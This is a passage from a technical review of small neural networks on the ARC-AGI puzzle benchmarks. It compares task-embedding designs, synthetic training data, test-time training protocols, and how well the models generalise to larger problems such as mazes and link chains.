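Here $s$ is a block of 53 numbers common to all recolourings, and each colour has a block $C$ of 51 numbers. A recolouring changes only the order of the nine colour blocks, so one small set of numbers covers all 362,880 possibilities. Two linear layers turn the orientation and recolouring into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which adjust the task vector:

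$$\gamma = W_\gamma[u_g; c_\pi] + b_\gamma, \qquad \beta = W_\beta[u_g; c_\pi] + b_\beta$$

$$e^{\text{comp}} = (1 + \gamma) \odot p_i + \beta$$

Finally, the model adds a private row $R_j$ of 32 numbers for version $j$, which the matrix $U$ expands to 512:

$$e = e^{\text{comp}} + m \odot U R_j$$

The model computes the gate $m$ from $e^{\text{comp}}$, and its values, between 0 and 1, control how much of the private row gets through. Some runs remove the gate by setting $m$ to 1.

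The researchers then trained on the usual data, with and without extra synthetic examples, and tested on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. All scores below allow two answers, and the CoSE runs have no gate.

| Embedding | Parameters in the embedding | Without synthetic data | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | about 449 million | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| Shared part only | 1.5 million | 51.5% | 79.3% |
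| CoSE (shared part and private rows) | about 30 million | 62.7% | 80.7% |

CoSE does slightly better than the full table with one-fifteenth of the parameters. Without synthetic data, the shared part alone scores 8.5 points below the full table, but with synthetic data it matches the full table, even though it stores nothing about individual versions. The latter score comes from a single run, but runs usually vary by only a point or two, much less than the gap it closes.

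The 448 million parameters aren't necessary for a high score. They seem to help mainly when examples are scarce, perhaps because the network hasn't yet learned how recolouring or rotating a puzzle changes its rule, and so has to store the rule for each version separately.

### More examples of the training rules

CoSE is one part of CHARM, a system that also uses synthetic training data, the usual voting and a 14-million-parameter recurrent network closely based on URM's. After extended training, CHARM solved 84.0% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. When Zhao and colleagues ran URM's code for comparison, it solved 61.8% and 18.2%. Like the earlier models, CHARM was trained transductively.

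Synthetic data adds new examples of a task's rule instead of rotating or recolouring existing ones. For ARC-AGI-1, the data came from Re-ARC, a collection of programs that Michael Hodel wrote by hand and published in 2024. It provides 1,000 new pairs for each of the 400 training tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 had no equivalent of Re-ARC, so Zhao and colleagues made Re-ARC2 for its 1,000 training tasks. Re-ARC already covered 391 of them. For each of the other 609, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote one program to generate pairs and another to check them. The checking program had to reproduce all of the task's official pairs, and every generated pair had to pass its check.

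Human reviewers had 19 of the 609 generators corrected, only two of which had the wrong rule. A second model, Claude Opus 5, then inspected all 609 and flagged 22. Seven of these had real faults, and nine were flagged because of mistakes in the official ARC examples. The same inspection flagged a larger share of the handwritten Re-ARC programs (27 of 400), so machine-written generators don't appear to be less reliable.

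On ARC-AGI-1, Re-ARC raised the full-table model's score from 60.0% to 78.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, Re-ARC2 raised the full-table model's score from 15.4% to 28.2% and the CoSE model's from 18.6% to 37.2%. The older Re-ARC data alone raised the CoSE model's ARC-AGI-2 score to 28.5%, so about half of that model's gain came from examples of ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

The generators cover only training tasks, and the evaluation tasks still had only their few demonstrations, so the improvement must come from something the model learned on other tasks. This qualifies a conclusion that ARC Prize drew from HRM, which lost only 10 of its 41 points when trained without the other tasks. Those tasks had only a few examples each, and a model evidently learns much more that carries over when it gets a thousand examples of each training rule.

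Another experiment supports this. The researchers repeated the evaluation tasks' demonstrations so that they made up more of the training data. Two repeats hardly changed the score, but ten lowered it from 79.3% to 69.3%, and a hundred lowered it to 55.4%. If the model solved these tasks mainly by fitting their demonstrations more closely, extra training on them should not have lowered the score so much.

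With the full table and no synthetic data, CHARM's network scores about the same as URM, so nearly all of the gain from 60% to 80% comes from data rather than architecture. Switching from the full table to CoSE adds 2 to 5 points on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, it adds 3 points without synthetic data and 9 points with it, so CoSE and synthetic data are each more effective when combined.

A high public score therefore depends a good deal on how well the training data covers the kinds of rule that ARC designers tend to use. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation task 070dd51e is a duplicate of training task 40853293, so Re-ARC generates extra examples of the evaluation task. One task is worth only a quarter of a point, but closely related tasks are probably more common than duplicates.

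### A label or a description

Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesise that a task's embedding stores its program and that the network is a shared interpreter that runs it. In ARC Prize's account of HRM, the program is stored in the weights, so the embedding would only label the task.

Researchers can test what the embeddings store by freezing a trained network, giving it an unseen task, and adjusting only the new embedding until the model reproduces the demonstrations. McGovern tried this on ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1, and the score stayed near zero. This result fits ARC Prize's account, in which the network has no program for the new task and a new embedding can't supply one.

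Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with networks that had the full table or the shared task vector. They tested models trained on ARC-AGI-1 on 233 training tasks and 114 public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-2 that weren't in the models' training data. For each task, they ran 1,000 training updates on its demonstrations. For comparison, they also let the whole model change, resetting it to the original weights for each task.

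| Embedding | What changes for a new task | Numbers changed per task | ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Its rows | about 500,000 | 19.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared part only | One task vector | 512 | 39.7% | 10.8% |
| CoSE | Task vector and private rows | about 32,000 | 43.6% | 12.2% |
| Full table | The whole model | about 14 million | 49.4% | 15.9% |
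| CoSE | The whole model | about 15 million | 46.3% | 15.2% |

Before this training, all the models scored below 2% on both sets. With CoSE, training new embeddings alone achieves most of what retraining the whole model does. The version with only a shared part solves about 40% of the training tasks, even though everything it learns about a new task has to fit into 512 numbers. The network had never trained on these tasks, so it must be able to carry out at least some rules specified by the embedding, which a pure table of stored tasks couldn't do.

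The model solves few unseen tasks. Its 12.2% score on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks amounts to about 14 out of 114, and the training tasks are mostly much easier than these. The unseen tasks it does solve may also be close variations on rules it already had.

The full table did much worse than the single task vector, even though it changed a thousand times as many numbers. The table has enough capacity, since it does as well as CoSE when the whole model can change. It probably did worse because each of its rows has to be learned from about three pairs, while the shared task vector is learned from every version of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that adding one shared vector per task to the full-table model improved it substantially. McGovern's near-zero score may therefore be due more to TRM's separate rows than to limits on what its network could do with a better embedding.

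A further test measured how much the frozen network retains about particular tasks. The researchers erased the embeddings of some old tasks and fitted them again, then did the same for some new tasks. The full-table model solved 100% of the old tasks but 40.6% of the new ones. The model with only a shared part solved 87.5% of the old tasks and 75.0% of the new ones. New tasks may be harder, but that would affect both models. The full-table model's much wider gap suggests that its network stores more about specific tasks, so that the embedding of an old task acts partly as a label. Zhao and colleagues describe these experiments as exploratory.

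They also trained the whole CoSE model on the 233 training tasks one after another, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights. It solved 52.4% of the tasks immediately after learning them, but only 20.9% at the end. The embeddings of the earlier tasks hadn't changed, so the loss came from changes in the network that uses them. Training apparently stores part of a rule in the network's weights when they are free to change.

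### Tuning VARC's task token

A second test uses VARC, an ordinary vision transformer without a refinement loop. It also has a 512-number embedding for each task, called a task token. VARC's usual test-time training adjusts the token and all the network's weights. Deliège and colleagues tested a method they called Embed-TTT, which adjusts only the token, less than 0.01% of the model.

| Tasks | Token only | Token and network together | Token first, then network |
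|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 17.2% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| ConceptARC | 14.4% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Mini-ARC (small grids) | 34.9% | 62.4% | 71.1% |

On ARC-AGI-1, a frozen network with a new token solves about a third as many tasks as a fully adjusted one. Some of the remaining failures come from not finding the right token, because the score rose to 20.3% when the researchers searched harder, using two tokens in succession and several starting points. Most of the tasks VARC normally solves still seem to require changes to the network.

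VARC can work without a meaningful token when its weights can change. Deliège and colleagues fixed the token at zero or at random values during full adjustment, and performance dropped only slightly. The network then has to solve only one task, so its weights can store the whole rule. TRM in its usual form can't do this, because its network has to handle hundreds of tasks at once and needs the embedding to tell them apart.

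VARC was also given its own training tasks as if they were new, to see where the tuned tokens would end up. When only the token was tuned, it returned close to the original, which was among its five nearest neighbours for 86% of the tasks. When the network was tuned as well, the original was among the five nearest for only 6.5% of the tasks, compared with 1.3% by chance.

A second experiment trained VARC on 15 simple rules, such as moving a single cell up or expanding it in all directions, with one task per rule. Tokens were then tuned for 150 new tasks that used the same rules. A linear classifier fitted to the 15 original tokens identified the correct rule from every new token. With full adjustment, its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

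Deliège and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the model can infer rules. Different tasks with the same rule led to matching tokens, which shows that the tokens represent the rule and not just the particular grids. But a token could still be an arbitrary label for a rule rather than a description of it. If the network stored 15 separate rules under 15 arbitrary labels, tuning a token for one of those rules would also lead to the matching label. Distinguishing labels from descriptions requires a test with rules that the network has never carried out.

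### Rules between and beyond the trained ones

Deliège and colleagues used 121 rules that each move one cell a fixed distance, up to five cells horizontally and five vertically. When plotted, the learned tokens formed an almost regular grid that matched these distances, which would not be expected if the tokens were arbitrary labels.

The researchers then trained the network on only some of the moves, froze it, and tuned tokens for the others. With 33 training moves, chosen so that each horizontal and vertical distance appeared three times, the network could make nearly all of the remaining 88. It had not been trained on these moves, so it must have combined a known horizontal distance with a known vertical one. This is good evidence that a token can describe a rule, at least in a small, regular family of rules.

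This combining has narrow limits. A network trained only on horizontal and vertical moves couldn't make diagonal ones. Moves longer than any in training also failed. The researchers tried to construct a token that would move a cell four places by combining moves of three and one, but found none that worked. They suspect that the network, which had never trained on such sums, can't carry them out whatever the token contains.

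Training on real ARC tasks didn't give VARC these abilities either. With its network frozen after that training, it solved only 19.8% of the move tasks, which a person would find trivial, given two attempts at each.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a recurrent network, using cellular automata. In these grids, every cell changes at each step according to a fixed rule about its neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. The network receives a 16-by-16 grid and has to predict the whole grid after one, two, four or eight steps. They trained it on 1,500 rules, each with only one of the four step counts, then tested each rule with the other three.

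| Embedding | Trained combinations of rule and step count | Untrained combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| Shared part only | 57.9% | 3.7% |
| CoSE | 58.9% | 2.7% |

The full table scores zero on new combinations because it has no trained row for them. The other two models add a vector for the rule to a vector for the number of steps, so they can at least form an embedding for any combination. Private rows improve the fit to trained combinations but make transfer slightly worse, which suggests that they make the model more likely to store each combination separately.

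Even the best transfer score is very low. CoSE solved 99% of one-step puzzles for rules it had trained on at one step, and 90% of two-step puzzles for rules it had trained on at two. A third of the untrained one-step puzzles use rules from that second group. If the rule vectors for that group described the underlying one-step rule, the model should have solved most of those puzzles and scored about 30% on untrained one-step puzzles overall, but it scored 1.6%. This suggests that the model had learned to predict what such a rule does in two steps, but not in a form that let it apply the rule once.

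## How well do the models solve tasks withheld from training?

A model's developers can't see the tasks in a hidden test set, but HRM and TRM still train on those tasks' demonstrations before they answer, because they need a trained embedding for every task. A good score on a hidden set is therefore evidence that the developers didn't fit their design to tasks they already knew, but not that a finished model can solve a new task without training on its demonstrations.

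To measure how well a model solves withheld tasks, researchers have to restrict its training. They can finish the shared training before introducing the evaluation tasks one at a time, skip the shared training, or freeze the weights and let only the model's internal description of the task change. Scores drop under each restriction, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and its training data.

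### TRM's scores on hidden tasks

ARC Prize repeated TRM's training and reports scores of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.76 per task, and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.10 per task. These scores are most likely from the semi-private test sets, although ARC Prize doesn't name the sets next to the figures. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize runs and verifies results on the semi-private sets, while developers report their own scores on public sets. The leaderboard lists a developer-reported score of 7.8% for TRM on a public ARC-AGI-2 set.

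If these are semi-private scores, TRM scored about 5 points below its published public score of 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, and less than 2 points below its public score on ARC-AGI-2. Both drops could easily be due to chance. With 100 hidden tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 40% runs from about 30% to 50%, and the ARC-AGI-2 drop amounts to about two tasks. On the semi-private sets, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at a slightly lower cost per task than TRM.

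### VARC and TRM under the same protocol

VARC, the vision model whose shared training excludes the evaluation tasks, seems to do better than TRM under a stricter protocol. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) place each grid on a fixed canvas and train a standard vision transformer to translate the input image into the output image. VARC's best score on ARC-AGI-1 is 60.4%, and its 18-million-parameter version scores 54.5%.

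These scores aren't directly comparable with TRM's 44.6%. VARC's shared training included about 400,000 synthetic pairs from Re-ARC, which CHARM also used. TRM used no synthetic data, but its training data included the evaluation tasks' demonstrations.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, at the University of Liège, removed both differences. They pretrained each model on only the 1,302 demonstration pairs of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They then adapted it to the 400 public evaluation tasks one at a time, resetting it to the pretrained weights after each task.

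They also controlled how much training each model received. They define a training budget $B$ as the total number of pairs presented to the model:

$$B = D \times V \times P$$

The number of demonstration presentations per task is $D \times V \times P$, where $D$ is the number of original demonstration pairs, $V$ is the number of versions of the task (the original plus its augmented copies), and $P$ is the average number of times each version is presented. At test time, VARC normally uses 51 versions and TRM uses 1,001. With three demonstrations and 100 presentations per version, that makes 15,300 presentations for VARC and 300,300 for TRM, so TRM gets about 20 times as much training on each task.

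The researchers combined five pretraining budgets with four test-time budgets, for 20 settings per model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within two answers, with TRM's score first and VARC's second. The test-time budgets are for a task with three demonstrations.

| Pretraining | 51 versions, 15,300 presentations | 51 versions, 300,300 presentations | 1,001 versions, 15,300 presentations | 1,001 versions, 300,300 presentations |
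|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 / 26.1 | 10.4 / 34.4 | 1.9 / 16.1 | 19.6 / 35.5 |
| 51 versions, 40 million presentations | 28.0 / 34.9 | 33.0 / 39.4 | 29.6 / 32.4 | 33.4 / 39.3 |
| 51 versions, 130 million presentations | 29.0 / 34.3 | 33.4 / 40.0 | 31.4 / 33.1 | 37.5 / 36.8 |
| 1,001 versions, 40 million presentations | 28.0 / 28.8 | 33.8 / 35.8 | 28.8 / 28.6 | 34.6 / 35.1 |
| 1,001 versions, 130 million presentations | 31.9 / 29.8 | 35.1 / 32.4 | 32.3 / 30.1 | 35.8 / 33.8 |

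TRM scores best with pretraining, at 37.5%, so it can do fairly well without training on all the evaluation tasks together. This score is 7 points below its published one, but the published model also had more training data, including the ConceptARC tasks and the training tasks' queries.

TRM scores 37.5% with pretraining and at most 19.6% without it, so about half of its score depends on having trained on other tasks. ARC Prize inferred a smaller role for transfer between tasks from HRM, which still solved 31% when trained only on the evaluation tasks. But HRM could learn from 400 tasks at once in that experiment, whereas TRM without pretraining had only one.

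The benefit of pretraining shrinks as test-time training gets longer. With 15,300 presentations, pretraining raises TRM's score from about 2% to around 30%, but with the largest test-time budget it less than doubles the score. Longer training on a single task can therefore replace part of what TRM gains from other tasks. That part could include skills that nearly every ARC task needs, such as copying a grid or marking the edges of the output. McGovern also found that training TRM on several tasks together was more efficient, and suggests that much of the shared learning may concern grid sizes and colours rather than transformations.

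A pretrained TRM also needs much less computation per task. With the smaller test-time budget, it trains for about two minutes per task on one A100 processor and solves up to 32% of tasks. Without pretraining, it trains for 23 minutes per task and solves 19.6%.

VARC's best score is 35.5% without pretraining and 40.0% with it, a smaller and less certain gain than TRM's. Each score comes from a single run, and the 40.0% is the best of 16 pretrained runs, while the 35.5% is the best of only four runs without pretraining, so the pretrained figure is more likely to be high by chance. With the largest test-time budget, pretraining changed VARC's score by between −1.8 and +3.8 points. TRM gained between 13.7 and 17.9 points in the same comparison, too much to attribute to chance.

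Pretraining on 1,001 versions of each training task instead of 51 lowered VARC's score in all eight comparisons. Longer test-time training was the only change that helped both models every time. It typically added 5 to 6 points and took more than ten times the computation.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck don't rank the two architectures, because VARC has more than twice as many parameters as TRM and makes ten predictions for each version of a query, while TRM makes one. They don't explain why VARC needs pretraining less than TRM does.

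VARC can learn a lot from other tasks when it has enough examples of them. Its published score of 54.5% comes from 40 million presentations in pretraining and 15,300 per task at test time. With the same numbers of presentations but no Re-ARC data, it scored 34.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because the second run used 51 versions of each training task instead of one, but the 20-point difference is close to the 18 points that Re-ARC added to CHARM's full-table model.

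### Training on a single task

Nobody appears to have trained HRM on one task at a time, but TRM's 19.6% is close to the 21% that ARC Prize expected of HRM. VARC's 35.5% shows that a network trained from scratch on one task can score well above 20%.

ARC Prize based that figure on CompressARC, which never trains on more than one task. Chollet and colleagues put HRM and TRM in the same category, as networks that start from scratch and learn each task from its own examples alone. That description fits CompressARC, but HRM and TRM normally train on hundreds of tasks together, and the Liège results show how much worse TRM performs without this joint training.

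Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, designed CompressARC around the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. They expect that, among computer programs that print every known grid of a task and any grid for the missing answer, the shortest will print the right answer.

Task 0520fde7, with its two panels and a grey column, shows why this might work. A program could store the three demonstrated outputs cell by cell, but it could be shorter if it computed them from the inputs with an instruction to mark every cell that is blue in both panels. The same instruction would also produce the missing answer.

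It isn't feasible to search through all possible programs, so CompressARC considers only those that turn an array of random numbers, $z$, into a full set of grids using a small neural network. It adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of $z$, which has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to minimise

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}(\text{predicted grids}, \text{known grids})$$

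The first term measures how much information $z$ contains about the task, compared with pure noise. The second measures how much more information it would take to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The missing output isn't part of the loss, so the network is free to fill it in. Unlike TRM, which learns to turn an input into an output, CompressARC generates all the inputs and outputs together.

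The loss doesn't count the length of the network's 76,000 weights, which could in principle store a whole task, but the architecture makes this difficult. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring $z$, or reordering the pairs, changes the output in exactly the same way. The weights alone therefore can't favour red over green or left over right. For task 0520fde7, the information that the marks are red would have to come from $z$, where it adds to the loss.

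CompressARC trains on one task at a time, making 2,000 updates in about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks within two answers and 34.75% of the training tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on one task at a time, and it solved only 0.75%. The results of single-task training therefore depend on the model's design.

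Liao and Gu designed much of CompressARC by hand, building in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell and adding up values along a row. They used the training tasks to improve their choices, which may be partly why CompressARC does better on those tasks than on the evaluation tasks, although the evaluation tasks could simply be harder. In the terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, CompressARC has very little experience but a lot of prior knowledge. Liao and Gu's comparison also includes a brute-force search over rules, without a neural network or training, that scored 40% on a private ARC-AGI-1 set.

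One puzzle gives unusually direct evidence that CompressARC found a rule. In task 272f95fa, light-blue lines divide the grid into nine boxes, and the task is to colour the middle box and the four boxes beside it according to their positions. After 50 updates, the network reproduced the lines. After 350, it gave the side boxes the right colours, and by 1,500 it had a complete answer. At the end, only four of the 18 arrays that make up $z$ still contained information, and they encoded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction, much as a person might describe the rule.

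Liao and Gu call this a lucky run. In some repeat runs, one of the four arrays lost its information and CompressARC usually got the answer wrong. On another task, it extended a pattern correctly for a short distance but guessed near the centre of the grid, because its layers can't carry a pattern very far.

### Adapting a pretrained TRM to hidden tasks

McGovern tested how well TRM could adapt to hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks under the rules of the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Entrants had twelve hours on four L4 GPUs, about 1/32 of the computation that TRM's full training requires. A TRM trained from scratch within that limit would have scored close to zero.

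Before the competition run, McGovern pretrained TRM on 1,280 public tasks, which took more than 700,000 updates over 48 hours on four H100 GPUs. During the run, the model trained on the hidden tasks' demonstrations for 12,500 updates. Counting repeats, it processed less than 1% as many pairs as in pretraining. The first quarter of this training changed only the embeddings for the new tasks, and the rest changed the whole network.

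The adapted model scored 6.67% on the semi-private set (eight of 120 tasks). The same pretrained model had scored 10% on the public evaluation set, but it had trained on those tasks' demonstrations throughout pretraining. A short adaptation therefore achieves about two-thirds of the score from full training, and roughly matches the 6.2% that ARC Prize reports for TRM.

All of these scores are uncertain because the models solved so few tasks. When McGovern resubmitted the same pretrained model with small changes to the procedure, its scores ranged from 3.33% to 6.67%. A model pretrained for longer on slightly more data scored 4.25%, which could also be due to chance. Another, pretrained mainly on hard tasks, scored 1.27%, perhaps because it had seen fewer kinds of rule.

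Evidence is mixed on whether more examples per rule would help. *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, a later release of TRM checkpoints, reports no clear gain on ARC-AGI-2 from adding Re-ARC data, while CHARM's ARC-AGI-2 scores rose substantially with that data. The recipes differ, and a gain of a few tasks would be hard to detect in a single TRM run.

McGovern's protocol falls between the usual ones. The model finishes pretraining before it receives the hidden tasks, but then trains on all of them together, so training on one can still improve results on another. McGovern also found that TRM's halting estimate works on demonstration pairs but doesn't reliably detect correct grids for the evaluation queries.

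### Searching for a rule with fixed weights

McGovern compares adapting TRM with using the Latent Program Network (LPN), which learns to represent rules as points in a continuous space and searches that space for a rule that fits a new task. In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) designed LPN to keep its weights fixed during the search.

An encoder first turns each demonstration pair $(x_i, y_i)$ into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the first guess at the rule, $z'_0$. A decoder then tries to produce each demonstrated output from its input and the guess. Gradient ascent changes the guess to make the correct outputs more probable:

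$$S(z) = \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1, z) + \cdots + \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n, z)$$

$$z'_k = z'_{k-1} + \alpha \, \nabla S(z'_{k-1})$$

Here $S(z)$ is the total log-probability of the correct outputs, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\theta$ are the decoder's fixed weights. After the search, the decoder applies the best vector to the query. This resembles tuning a new task embedding for a frozen TRM, but LPN starts from an informed guess and is trained to make its latent space suitable for the search.

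Macfarlane and Bonnet also train LPN to predict each output using vectors from the other pairs only. If the encoder received the output that the decoder has to produce, it could store that output in the vector without representing a rule.

The researchers first tested LPN on a simple artificial task. A blue cell in a ten-by-ten grid marks where to paste a four-by-four pattern, and the solver has to learn the pattern from the demonstrations. They then tested it on patterns outside the training distribution. LPN solved none of these without searching, 59.9% after ten search steps and 88.0% after 100. A comparison network that updated its weights at test time never solved more than 1.8%.

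This large gain is an average over three training runs, but every test task has the same form. The decoder can already paste patterns, so the search only has to find the right one. VARC's frozen network showed a similar ability when it combined learned horizontal and vertical distances into new moves.

Macfarlane and Bonnet trained a 178-million-parameter LPN on Re-ARC examples of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They then tested it on the original versions of those tasks, which it hadn't seen, and on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Searching raised its score from 68.75% to as much as 80.0% on the original training tasks, and from 7.75% to 15.5% on the evaluation tasks. This doubled the number of evaluation tasks solved, from 31 to 62, but LPN still scored about five times as high on tasks whose rules it had trained on.

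McGovern suggests that searching can combine operations the network has already learned but can't add new ones. VARC's results fit this explanation, because it solved only about a third as many evaluation tasks with its network frozen. CHARM's results fit less well, because freezing the network lowered its CoSE version's score by only about 3 points.

But fixed weights can't be the only reason for LPN's low score. BDH-CQ, which also keeps its weights fixed, scores 29.5% (see the next section). Macfarlane and Bonnet's comparison network, which did update its weights, reached only 16.0% on the evaluation tasks. Macfarlane and Bonnet attribute LPN's difficulty to the narrow range of rules in its training data. McGovern also mentions TRM's wider set of augmentations and its recursion as possible reasons for the gap between LPN and TRM, but nobody has tested these explanations separately.

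### Scores by access to the evaluation tasks

The table first lists the systems that trained on the demonstrations from all the evaluation tasks together. ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation set unless marked "hidden", which means the semi-private set. The systems also differ in size, training data and computation, so only comparisons between rows for the same model come close to showing the effect of access to the demonstrations. VARC's first two rows differ mainly in training data.

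| System | Evaluation demonstrations used in training | What changes at test time | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | All tasks together, mixed with other tasks | Whole model, trained in the same run | 32% (hidden) | 2% (hidden) |
| TRM | All tasks together, mixed with other tasks | Whole model, trained before answering | 40% (probably hidden) | 6.2% (probably hidden) |
| TRM, adapted by McGovern | All tasks together, after pretraining on public tasks | Whole model | – | 6.67% (hidden) |
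| VARC with Re-ARC data | One task at a time, after pretraining | Whole model | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| VARC without Re-ARC data | One task at a time, after pretraining | Whole model | 40.0% | – |
| TRM, inductive protocol | One task at a time, after pretraining | Whole model | 37.5% | – |
| VARC without pretraining | One task only | Whole model, from random weights | 35.5% | – |
| CompressARC | One task only | Whole model and $z$, from scratch | 20% | 4% |
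| TRM without pretraining | One task only | Whole model, from random weights | 19.6% | – |
| LPN | One task at a time, after training on Re-ARC | Only the vector that represents the rule | 15.5% | – |

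## Do the models extend a rule beyond the sizes and depths shown?

Withholding whole tasks tests whether a model can learn a new rule. Researchers can also keep the rule and make the problem bigger, with more items to sort, more deeply nested frames or a larger maze. Recursive models seem well suited to this because they can repeat the same update as many times as a problem needs. Some do apply a rule far beyond the sizes they trained on, but small changes to the puzzle or the training can prevent this.

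A model can fail on a larger problem for two reasons. In a rule failure, it has learned a different rule that agrees with the intended one only on the examples it saw. In an execution failure, it has learned the right rule but misapplies it, for instance because small errors build up.

If task 0520fde7 had panels of ten by ten cells instead of three by three, a model that had learned to compare nine particular pairs of cells would fail however long it ran. One that had learned to mark overlaps might still misalign a few cells. Both could produce a nearly correct grid, so telling them apart would take further evidence.

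### Larger mazes and longer runs

The idea of solving larger problems by running more iterations predates HRM. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained "deep thinking" networks, which apply the same few image-processing layers repeatedly, to mark the shortest path in a picture of a maze. A maze counted as solved only if every pixel was right. The networks were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 pixels and tested on mazes of 13 by 13. They solved about half of the larger mazes with the 20 iterations used in training, and over 70% with 25.

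The networks behaved similarly on a task that marks each position in a string of bits with 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so that 1001 becomes 1110. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved about 35% of 40-bit strings with 11 iterations and over 90% with more iterations. The answer settled from left to right, much as it would for a person working through the string.

A follow-up, *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), called this amount of extrapolation "quite modest". Its network, DT-Net, receives the problem again at every iteration, as HRM and TRM later did, so the original maze remains available at every step.

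Later work confirmed that such networks can solve mazes much larger than those they trained on. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran DT-Net for 3,000 iterations on mazes of up to 99 by 99 pixels. It solved all 100 test mazes at every size, although it had trained only on 9 by 9 mazes.

DT-Net did much worse when the mazes changed in other ways. Its training mazes had no loops, and the path always started at a dead end. When the starting point had several open neighbours, DT-Net solved only 72% of mazes, even at the training size. When the mazes had loops, its accuracy fell rapidly, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help.

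DT-Net's wrong answers on mazes with loops resemble those of dead-end filling, a method that fills in dead ends one after another until only the path remains. This always works if the maze has no loops, but a loop has no dead end, so it stays in the answer. DT-Net also left loops in its answers. Over 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where the method gives a wrong answer. This is a rule failure, because the network carried out its method correctly but the method doesn't find shortest paths in general.

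The failures at open starting points are harder to explain, since dead-end filling would solve those mazes. Errors accumulating over a long run don't explain them, because the failures happen on small mazes and are barely more common on large ones. DT-Net may have learned a version of dead-end filling that also relies on how its training mazes begin.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on data that included mazes with loops. Even a tiny share of these mazes greatly improved accuracy on loops. However, the new networks were worse at extending to larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't match them to any known algorithm.

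Results on other problems are mixed. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some training runs produced models that could add binary numbers far longer than those in training, while other runs of the same design produced models that failed at lengths just beyond them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports that, for models trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, success at sizes 8 to 10 depends much more on the puzzle's structure than on the model's size. Those models were trained on complete step-by-step solutions, so even training on every step doesn't guarantee that a model can solve larger puzzles.

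### When the right rule breaks down

Execution failures are easiest to identify when researchers can intervene in the hidden state, as Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) did with small looped transformers in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. In one task, the model receives a starting point in a network and a list of links to follow, and has to name the point where the chain ends. The models trained on chains of up to 11 links, with only the final answers as targets.

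As it follows a chain of links, one of the models stores its current location in the hidden state at a fixed position. Liang and colleagues could read the correct location from that position after every link on chains of 14 links, which are longer than the chains it was trained on. The model had therefore learned a step that it could reuse on longer chains.

The model failed on chains of 29 links, getting the next location right only 5.5% of the time between the 12th and 19th links. Replacing the hidden state at that position with one from the same stage of a shorter chain, which had the same links up to that point, raised accuracy to 83.6%. The weights hadn't changed, so they still contained the rule, and the failure came from a hidden state that had deteriorated on the longer input.

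Such errors matter more as a chain grows, because these models rarely recover from them. If each step goes wrong with probability $h$, the chance of completing $K$ steps without an error is

$$S_K = (1-h)^K$$

A model that gets 2% of steps wrong completes 82% of ten-step chains but only 36% of fifty-step chains. Accuracy can fall even faster because, as Liang and colleagues found, the hidden state also becomes less reliable with depth. More iterations don't necessarily help. According to a mathematical analysis in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), the learned update that carries information farther also determines when further iterations become harmful.

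A correct answer to a long problem doesn't prove that the model carried out every step, either. Another of Liang and colleagues' tasks starts with a number $s$ and repeatedly replaces it with the remainder of $sx + 1$ after division by $M$, using a new multiplier $x$ each time. If $M$ is 10 and $x$ is 5, the result is 6 for every odd $s$ and 1 for every even $s$. A model can therefore discard most of the information from earlier steps and still answer correctly. When $M$ is prime, this shortcut is mostly unavailable, and the models generalised to longer problems much less often.

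### BDH-CQ and rules learned from demonstrations

A maze network needs only one rule, which it learns in training. An ARC solver also has to infer the rule from a few demonstrations, and the rule it infers may work only at the sizes shown. BDH-CQ, Pathway's 150-million-parameter model, can be tested for this without retraining.

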